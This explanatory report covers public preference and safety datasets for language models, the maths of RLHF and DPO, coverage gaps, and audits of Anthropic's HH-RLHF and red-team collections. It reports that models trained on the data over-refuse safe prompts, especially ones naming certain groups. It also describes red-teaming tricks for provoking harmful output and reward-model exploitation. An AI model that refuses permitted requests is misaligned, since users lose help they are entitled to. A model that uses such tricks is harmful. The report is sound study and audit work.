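# What public preference and safety datasets for language models cover, and what they leave out

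## How these datasets are made and how their coverage can be measured

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Much of this later training uses recorded judgements that one answer is better than another. A *preference dataset* is a collection of prompts, each with two or more model answers and a record of which answer the judge preferred. A *safety dataset* is a collection of prompts, conversations or labelled texts for testing or training how a model handles harmful material. It often contains only requests sorted into *harm categories*, such as fraud or self-harm, without paired answers. A *red-team collection* holds recorded attempts, by people or programs, to make a model behave badly. The people who write the prompts or judge the answers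 are *annotators*, but in many recent datasets a language model does some or all of this work, and the result is called *synthetic data*.

Universities, companies and volunteer groups have published many of these datasets since the early 2020s. Developers of open models train on them, and researchers use them to compare training methods and to test models for safety. How useful they are depends partly on their *coverage*, meaning the extent to which a dataset includes the kinds of prompts, answers and judges that occur in deployment. A dataset can be large and carefully labelled and still contain almost no conversations in Swahili, or almost none in which the harmful request first appears in the fifth message.

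### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks a model what to do about a landlord who is keeping the whole deposit over one scratch on the floor. The model produces two answers. The first is that a landlord can usually charge only for damage beyond ordinary wear, and that the tenant could ask for an itemised bill. The second is to withhold next month's rent. An annotator prefers the first, and the dataset gains one record: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It only has to be judged better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong.

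*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking implies a winner for every pair of answers, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

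To train on comparisons, developers need to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from the 1950s. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

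When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a two-point gap about 88%. Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers fit a neural network, the *reward model*, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

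In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty is there for a reason that bears on coverage. The reward model is accurate only near the data that it learned from, and a language model that drifts far from there can collect high scores for bad answers.

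*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies each probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising term $Z(x)$. That term is a sum over all possible answers, which is far too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

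$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

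Here $D$ is the preference dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does not change during training. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from before. Each logarithm measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when this logarithm grows more for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

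### Why a rare situation gets little weight

The important symbol for coverage is $\mathbb{E}$. Sort the pairs into categories, let $q_c$ be the share of category $c$ in the dataset, and let $\mathcal{L}_c$ be the average loss inside it. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \sum_c q_c\, \mathcal{L}_c$$

and the same split holds for the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. At the start of DPO the model in training equals the reference, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Learning a category with a 0.2% share perfectly would lower the total by about 0.0014. An improvement of 0.0028 in a category that fills half the dataset would do as much. Cleaner labels change $\mathcal{L}_c$ and leave $q_c$ where it was.

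However, the DPO gradient also gives each pair a weight, which is larger when the model currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order. This weight starts at one half for every pair and cannot exceed one, so the influence of a rare pair that the model keeps getting wrong can at most double. The influence of common pairs shrinks as the model learns them, and the rare ones would presumably catch up over very many passes through the data. But developers tend not to make many passes. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model began to overfit after one.

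Developers using RLHF choose a mix of prompts twice, first to train the reward model and then for reinforcement learning, and the two mixes can differ. InstructGPT used prompts from customers and annotators to train its reward model, but only customer prompts, roughly 31,000 of them, for reinforcement learning.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that the mix of data matters more than the amount. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a general benchmark for such models. For most datasets and most tasks, adding examples did not help. On safety, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. Noisy labels also did less damage than one might expect. When the researchers swapped the preferred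 and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs, the reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, though the lower figure is worse than it sounds because guessing already gets half the pairs right.

A model will not necessarily fail in a situation that its dataset lacks, because it may generalize from common prompts to rare ones. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English and contained very little code, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. However, it often replied in English to requests in another language. It also went along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set held too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to question them. These were informal observations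 of a 2022 model, and the team did not measure how often either behaviour occurred. They are enough to show that a situation's low share of a dataset is a reason to test the model there, but not to predict the result.

The same averaging affects safety tests. A benchmark's overall score is usually a mean over its prompts, so a model could fail every prompt in a harm category that makes up 1% of the benchmark and still score 99%.

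### Prompts, candidate answers and judges

Most discussion of coverage concerns the tasks, topics, languages and length of prompts, where length includes the number of exchanges. A *single-turn* item is one prompt with one answer, and a *multi-turn* item is a conversation with several exchanges. Lambert notes that annotators normally judge only the last answer in a conversation, but that some projects collect a judgement at every turn and then continue from the preferred answer. Developers can turn such a conversation into several training prompts, so one ten-turn conversation might appear in a dataset's statistics as one item or as ten.

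Coverage of candidate answers gets less attention. In the tenant example, a careful adviser would ask where the flat is, because the rules on deposits differ from country to country. Neither candidate asks this, so even an expert annotator cannot record a preference for asking, and the pair does not directly train the model to ask. The problem grows when the candidates are similar. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of the two answers in each pair and found far more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF, where the answers came from models of one family, than in UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset.

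These datasets also depend on who does the judging. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. When several contractors judged the same material, they agreed about 73% of the time. Small pools of annotators are common for other datasets too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Peking University built PKU-SafeRLHF with 28 annotators.

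The Bradley–Terry reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the judge, so it cannot record which group in such a pool held a minority view. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer and 30% the other, the fitted reward is about 0.85 points higher for the majority's answer, and the minority's only effect is to narrow that gap. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward models had merely learned the tastes of individual contractors. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% on contractors whose judgements the models had not seen, which suggests they had not. But the unseen contractors came from the same workforce, so the check has little bearing on people outside it.

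### A coverage ratio, and why crossed counts matter

A simple way to put a number on prompt coverage is to divide the share of a category in the dataset by its share in deployment:

$$C_c = \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the category's share of the *deployment distribution*, the mix of inputs that a model receives from people and programs in use. For example, if 2% of a dataset and 40% of a product's traffic are in languages other than English (both figures are invented), the ratio is 0.05, so those languages' share of the dataset is a twentieth of their share of the traffic. A ratio of one is not necessarily the right target, because developers have good reason to over-represent requests that are rare and dangerous. A category can also have a high ratio and still contain too few examples to learn from.

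OpenAI, unusually, knew the mix of real requests when it built InstructGPT. Contractors sorted customers' prompts and found that about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming. About 18% were classification and question answering, which public collections favour because they are easy to score. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of InstructGPT's base model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, two such collections. They compared both with a baseline, the same base model fine-tuned on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. On customers' prompts, annotators preferred the FLAN model to the baseline in about 30% of comparisons and the T0 model in about 27%. Only a small part of the baseline's prompts came from customers; contractors wrote the rest, some to match uses that people had described when applying for access. The collections differ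 from the baseline's data in more than topic, so the mix of tasks may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's figures also describe only its Playground, a web page for trying out the models, because the team left out traffic from finished products.

Most outsiders don't have $p_c$. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score for disclosing data about how people use the models was 25%, and no company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use. Exceptions such as Anthropic's analysis of a million consumer conversations allow rough ratios for ordinary tasks. Ratios for harm categories are harder to estimate. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarised findings by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, that more is known about usage than ever before but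 the prevalence of harms is still unknown. An auditor can therefore often say that a dataset has few prompts about stalking, for instance, but can seldom say whether it has too few relative to how often the subject comes up in real use.

Even the numerator can mislead when an audit gives only one property at a time. Take an illustrative dataset of 100,000 pairs, of which 2% are non-English, 4% concern safety and 10% are multi-turn. Each share looks modest but usable: 2,000 pairs, 4,000 and 10,000. If the three properties are independent, the number of pairs that have all of them is

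$$100{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.04 \times 0.10 = 8$$

Spread over ten languages, that is less than one multi-turn safety conversation per language.

The assumption that the three properties are independent is a guess. The true count of pairs with all three is zero if the safety prompts all came from an English-speaking red team, and 2,000 if the non-English material all came from a project that recorded long conversations about harmful requests. The three published percentages are compatible with either count or anything in between. Properties in real datasets often occur together, because builders tend to assemble a dataset from several sources, each with its own language, format and purpose. An audit that has labelled every pair for these three properties can settle the count with little extra work by publishing the eight cells of the cross-table.

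### How auditors label the content, and how they err

All such shares depend on a person or program deciding what each item is about. In manual coding, people read the items and assign categories from a written scheme. This handles context best, but it is slow, so auditors usually read only a sample. A sample of 1,000 from the dataset above would probably contain none of the eight pairs. Coders also disagree. For the transparency index, two team members independently judged each of 1,300 items against written criteria and differed on 138, a little over a tenth. This is only a rough guide, since they were assessing company documents rather than prompts. Disagreement would probably be more common with a vaguer category, such as "harmful advice".

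Topic clustering sorts texts without a fixed set of categories. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups texts with similar numbers, and the auditor then names the groups. The number of groups the auditor chooses largely determines which topics can be identified, and a small topic can be absorbed into a larger, similar one. Clusters may also form around language or format, so that all the French prompts end up in one group whatever they are about.

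Language models now commonly do the labelling. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used one to label every item in five open preference datasets for task, difficulty, quality, language and safety, which would be a very large job for human readers. They also checked the recorded preferences with a separate reward model, whose scores matched only 70–80% of them in four of the datasets. Some of the mismatches are probably mistakes in the data, but the reward model was itself trained on preference datasets and makes its own errors, and where two answers are nearly identical there may be no right verdict. Automatic labels are also least reliable where coverage questions are most pressing. Ziems and colleagues review evidence that language-identification programs are unreliable on languages with little text online, and that toxicity classifiers show racial and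 linguistic bias.

Keyword search needs the fewest resources of any method and is the easiest to reproduce. It wrongly flags a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process, and it misses a message that describes a suicidal plan without using any word on the list. An English list finds almost nothing in Hausa text.

Small labelling error rates distort the counts of rare categories most. If a labelling program wrongly labels one pair in a thousand as a multi-turn, non-English safety conversation, it adds about 100 false members to the eight real ones, and the audit will report about thirteen times the true number. Accurate counts of rare categories seem to require a person to read the pairs.

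### What companies do not publish

All of these methods need the data itself, and the leading companies do not release theirs. Djuhera and colleagues state that most frontier models come without their preference pairs. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human-judged sets are in Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Eight of the 13 companies in the December 2025 transparency index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subject areas of their training data, or about whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it. The index's average total score had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year, although Wan and colleagues had also rewritten most of the criteria and made some of them stricter.

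New laws have changed this only slightly. Since 1 January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data under twelve headings, and the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) found the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists human-labelled data and user data among its sources, but companies across the industry still in effect don't disclose the composition of such data. xAI is also trying to stop California from enforcing its law against the company. A judge refused to block enforcement, and on 18 November 2026 xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse that decision. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

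European regulators can now learn more about models than the public can. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documentation from model providers and run its own evaluations. But documents given to a regulator do not automatically become public, and the paper argues that providers still have no duty to disclose their judgement calls, such as when to stop testing, as decisions.

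A gap in the published datasets is only weak evidence of a gap in the private ones. A company may have paid for many thousands of safety conversations in Hausa, or for none, and outsiders cannot tell which. The published datasets are most informative about the open models trained on them and the research that uses them. For the leading companies, the closest thing to direct evidence is what they have released, much of which is several years old.

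## Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons

One of those older releases is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made public in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data while testing whether RLHF could make an assistant both helpful and harmless. Many researchers have since used the dataset to test training methods, and at least three outside groups audited its contents in 2024.

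### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Workers held open-ended chats with a model. At each turn, the model gave two answers, and the worker picked one and continued the chat from it. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* answer, so the "preferred" answer in these pairs is the one the worker did not pick. Anthropic chose this rule to find out how badly a determined user could make its models behave. In early trials where workers picked the less harmful answer, some found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and they made mistakes.

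The data came in three parts, as the models improved:

| Part | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model selecting from (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

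HH-RLHF is a multi-turn dataset in which a conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Its roughly 162,000 comparisons therefore come from only about 40,000 conversations, and many comparisons share most of their text with others from the same conversation.

In the multi-turn harmlessness data, each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so by the third or fourth message the history usually contains several answers that were each the worse of two. A well-behaved model would seldom produce such a history. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. In related work, Anthropic collected a separate set of 38,961 recorded red-team attacks.

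Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic recruited US-based people with a "Masters" qualification. It hired others through the freelance site Upwork. It also tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries, but judged their data to be considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. At one stage about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic vetted workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were rather than by how well they chose between answers, because it expected people who write well to judge well too. About 30 "select" workers eventually received the high-priority tasks, while a second pool from Mechanical Turk mainly did red-teaming.

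When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, though on different material. Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model was also less accurate on them than on the rest. They did not expect the workers to check facts much, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

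The workers had very little guidance on what counted as harm. The red-teaming instructions asked them to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. A later message suggested tricks, such as telling the model that it had explained yesterday how to get away with robbing a bank, but did not define harm.

Bai and colleagues deliberately left the meaning of "harmful" open. They wanted to test training techniques rather than prescribe values, and they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They also thought that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models behave, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a better dataset. These seem like good reasons for an experiment, but the crowd was small and mostly lived in one country, so a few dozen people decided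 much of what counted as harmful.

### What the conversations are about

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited this dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, and believed theirs was the first external audit of a preference dataset. About 73% of the pairs are helpfulness comparisons, and topic clustering showed that these are often about cooking, history or holidays. "Oregano" and "squash" are among their most distinctive words. The harmlessness conversations cover digital piracy, relationships and alcohol, and their most distinctive words are mostly slurs and terms related to crime. The only topic in both parts was the interaction between worker and assistant.

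The split is probably less clean than this suggests, because the auditors clustered each part separately and had to match the topics afterwards. Still, it suggests that a model could do well on much of the dataset by recognising the subject, answering questions about squash and deflecting questions about alcohol, without working out what the user intends. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models first classified a conversation as one kind or the other and then scored the answer based on that.

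In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted the conversations by the human value at stake. Five researchers coded 6,501 of them by hand. Practical information seeking made up 37% and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake 31%. The rest involved duty and accountability (9.5%), civility and tolerance (7.6%), empathy and helpfulness (6.1%), well-being and peace (5.9%), and justice and human or animal rights (3.1%). Their examples for duty, civility and justice are all hostile requests, such as how to buy a slave or rob a dentist. Sincere questions about justice, such as one from someone whose employer is withholding wages, may therefore make up even less than 3.1%.

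The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. The mix was almost the same for preferred and rejected answers: 33.8% and 33.7% for knowledge, 31.7% and 31.8% for information seeking, and 1.76% for justice and rights in both. Obi and colleagues describe these as values embedded in the dataset, but it seems more accurate to call them subjects that users raised, since their shares barely differ between preferred and rejected answers.

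The classifier's input limit may contribute. It took in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the average prompt alone is about 155 tokens, according to Chehbouni and colleagues' figures, so the limit probably cut off the answer in many cases.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to label all 160,800 training pairs. For the topic labels, the team supplied a list of broad Wikipedia headings, such as health, history and technology. The model added law, business, education and government so often that the team put them on the list. Civic and professional subjects evidently occur in the data, though cooking is more typical.

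Chehbouni and colleagues also grouped the workers' prompts in the harmlessness part into ten clusters: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and "irrelevant". Many of the examples reflect the workers' time and place, such as questions about how to make a fake vaccine card, where to find marijuana in Orlando, and what a US senator's home address is. No cluster is labelled self-harm, disinformation or hacking, though prompts on those subjects may be in other clusters, since the auditors settled on ten.

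The prompts also vary widely in severity. One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about rape and violent crime. The dataset has no severity labels, so a developer who trains on it as published gives both kinds of pair the same nominal weight.

### Why a less harmful answer may not be harmless

Chehbouni and colleagues next looked at the answers labeled as preferred for harmlessness. They read 400 conversations to devise a coding scheme and then coded a random 4,200, about a tenth of the harmlessness data. They counted an answer as acceptable if the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Only 11.8% met that standard. Another 44.5% were unhelpful because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or failed to understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful because the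 model complied with the request or expressed hostile opinions about minority groups.

In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected answer proposes accusing him of an earlier killing as well, while the preferred answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The preferred answer may be less harmful, but it is still a bad example for a model to learn from.

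The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a pair with one good answer and one poor one can look the same as a pair with one bad answer and one appalling one. Anthropic asked workers how strongly they preferred an answer and dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences, but a worker can strongly prefer one harmful answer to another. The risk is more direct when developers first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers, a common step before DPO, because this trains the model to imitate the harmful ones too.

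Workers could choose only from the answers the model generated, so a clearer definition of harm would not have fixed this. Nearly all the harmlessness answers came from the early model, while most of the helpfulness answers came from better ones. More rejection sampling, or an option to mark both answers as unacceptable, would probably have helped more. The problem also appears in BeaverTails, a later safety dataset. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, its original annotators had labelled 45% of the preferred answers as harmful.

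The overall percentages are more trustworthy than any single label. The auditors coded most conversations only once. They coded 400 a second time and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With these categories, that means the two codings agreed on roughly 70% of items. The totals were similar, with 54 acceptable answers in one coding and 60 in the other. However, the second set of counts adds up to 413 instead of 400, so it must contain an error.

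The SEAL labels show less harm in the preferred answers. GPT-4 Turbo rated 94% of all preferred answers harmless, along with 90% of the rejected ones. Even if all the preferred answers it did not rate harmless came from the harmlessness part, they would make up only about 22% of that part, half the share that Chehbouni and colleagues found. The results may differ because Revel and colleagues asked only about the last answer, whereas a human coder reading a whole conversation may also have counted harmful answers from earlier turns. GPT-4 Turbo may also have been more lenient. Carefully reading a few hundred conversations that both teams labelled would help to explain the difference.

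The audits are more consistent on other points. Refusals made up 4.8% of preferred answers in the SEAL labels, or at most 18% of the harmlessness part, which is compatible with the 11.8% that Chehbouni and colleagues found acceptable. Obi and colleagues also found preferred answers with unethical content, including one that complied with a request to make society less beneficial to women.

Many pairs also seem hard to tell apart. In 73% of them, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favored neither answer. That figure somewhat overstates the similarity, because yes-or-no labels miss differences of degree. But a public reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF still disagreed with the recorded preference in 26% of pairs, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the workers even more often. The preferences do reflect some real differences, however. Preferred answers were about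 half as likely as rejected ones to breach someone's privacy (0.6% against 1.2%) or to discriminate (1.3% against 2.4%), and less than half as likely to contain insults (0.4% against 1.1%) or sexually explicit text (0.3% against 0.7%).

### Refusals when a prompt names a demographic group

Chehbouni and colleagues searched both parts for 50 identity terms. "Old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness prompts, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts. They suspected that a model trained on this data would learn to treat some groups' names as signs of a harmful request.

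To test this, they trained three small models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on three versions of the data. One had only the helpfulness pairs, one was the full dataset, and one left out every pair whose prompt contained an identity term, about 4% of the total. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. They tested the results on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts, some of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The table gives the share of answers that counted as refusals, first for safe prompts and then for unsafe ones:

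| Model | Helpfulness pairs only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness pairs made the models refuse more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. It also made the models less toxic. On a separate benchmark of toxic prompts, the chance that GPT-2 would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16%. It fell less for the other two models.

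The differences between groups were much larger. The team inserted each of the 50 terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about absurd forms of discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Removing the identity terms from the training data lowered the refusal rate for nearly every group.

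This supports the idea that the models had linked certain names with harm, but doesn't prove it. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so the filtering may have made them less likely to refuse prompts in general. A fourth version, with the same number of harmlessness pairs removed at random, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Many of the responses counted as refusals were also not refusals. The team searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can appear when a model says it doesn't understand the question. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologised and asked the user to rephrase, while the one trained only on helpfulness pairs answered. One would expect this if the 44.5% of preferred answers that were unhelpful had taught the models to respond as if they didn't understand.

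The auditors chose older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute the new behaviour to HH-RLHF. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the dataset contains a harmful shortcut that a model can learn, but it provides little evidence of how often a large current model would use it. In a related test, Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness pairs ten times as much weight. Their smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest, with 52 billion, lost 1.5%. A larger model might similarly be better at telling a hostile question about a group from an ordinary one.

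### How researchers have used the dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed the 100 papers citing Bai and colleagues that Google Scholar ranked most relevant. Fewer than half were about safety. They list only 16 that used the data, eight for safety work and eight to compare optimisation methods. The rest cited the paper as background.

Half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the auditors complain that the literature treats it as an inevitable result of making models safe. Bai and colleagues had blamed it partly on how they collected their data. Early in the project, their models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and a model could score well on red-teaming prompts just by declining to answer. They advised others to have workers pick the best answer instead, so that models could learn to explain why a request is harmful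 and talk the user out of it. But they also expected some of the tension to be real, so the papers that assume a trade-off are not entirely wrong.

The dataset is still used, though apparently less than at its peak. Revel and colleagues recorded about 108,000 monthly downloads in August 2024, down from 330,000 the month before. A later, undated listing on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, showed 39,100 downloads, presumably also for one month. These counts are a rough measure of use because automated scripts can download the same files many times. Researchers have also compared the kinds of claims users make in HH-RLHF with those in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets with wider pools of judges.

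AIKosh, the Indian government's portal for AI data, also lists the dataset, but its *Anthropic HH-RLHF* page showed only three downloads after an update in August 2026. Some recent users use only part of the data. For *Olmo-HH-Helpful*, the developer xiaoqingsun004 applied DPO to a version of Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, with the base helpfulness comparisons and none of the harmlessness ones.

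## Anthropic's red-team collection

Anthropic released its separate set of 38,961 red-team attacks in August 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how workers produced them between November 2021 and June 2022. Anthropic gathered the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF in a similar way, but here each record is a whole conversation, with the attacker's description of the plan, a rating of how well it worked and an anonymous worker ID. The collection therefore gives a fairly direct view of which harms people try when they can choose almost freely.

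### How the task steered the attacks

The 324 workers, all based in the United States, came from Mechanical Turk (307) and Upwork (17). As before, their job was to get an assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and to pick the more harmful of two answers at each turn. Anthropic suggested four exchanges, and most conversations had between one and four. Workers then rated each attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted one model with 52 billion parameters, because Anthropic needed comparisons from that model to train its reward model.

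Several features of this task probably influenced which harms appear. Two of the three adjectives in the instruction describe rudeness, so a worker who took it literally would try to elicit a slur before bad tax advice. The instruction is also written for a hostile user. False reassurance harms someone who sincerely asks about chest pain, but workers told to make a model "behave badly" might not think to test for it. Anthropic also showed workers a short list of example topics, which were easy places to start.

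The instructions advised workers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance and let them avoid anything they found distressing. This seems to have protected them, since most reported enjoying the work, but it probably also reduced the number of attacks about child abuse or suicide. Paying Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations also rewarded speed, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for some group. Ganguli and colleagues did not compare different instructions, so the size of each effect is unknown.

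### Which harms are common and which are rare

Anthropic had Upwork workers tag a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. Half of the attacks were on the 52-billion-parameter model with only a prompt to make it safe, and half were on a version trained with RLHF. Three reviewers read each attack, and each could give it up to two of 20 tags. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or cheating), and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse. "Other" was also common, which suggests that the list missed a good deal.

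The tags may exaggerate the dominance of hate speech. A reviewer can tag one racist insult as both discrimination and hate speech, while crime is split among tags such as fraud, weapons, property crime and banned substances. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, instead ran topic clustering on the whole collection, which put each attack in at most one of 38 topics. Some of the topics were:

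| Topic | Attacks | Share of all 38,961 |
|---|---|---|
| Racist language | 3,484 | 8.9% |
| Theft | 3,135 | 8.0% |
| Sexual content | 2,877 | 7.4% |
| Home addresses and other personal information | 1,713 | 4.4% |
| Illegal drugs | 1,601 | 4.1% |
| Bombs | 838 | 2.2% |
| Hacking | 626 | 1.6% |
| Suicide | 311 | 0.8% |
| Covid-19 | 266 | 0.7% |
| Kidnapping | 166 | 0.4% |

When the researchers grouped the topics into five broad risks, "malicious uses" accounted for 45% of the attacks that had a topic, and discriminatory or hateful content for 36%. So whether hate or crime ranks first depends on how finely the scheme divides each. Broad groups can also hide rare harms. The published totals add up only if suicide and abortion count as malicious uses, although the paper's mapping table places them elsewhere.

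These counts are rough. The program left 11,365 attacks (29%) without a topic and could not form a topic with fewer than 150 attacks, so a subject with 100 would not show up. Neither financial fraud nor child abuse has its own topic. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks that sought personal information, little more than half the number in the table.

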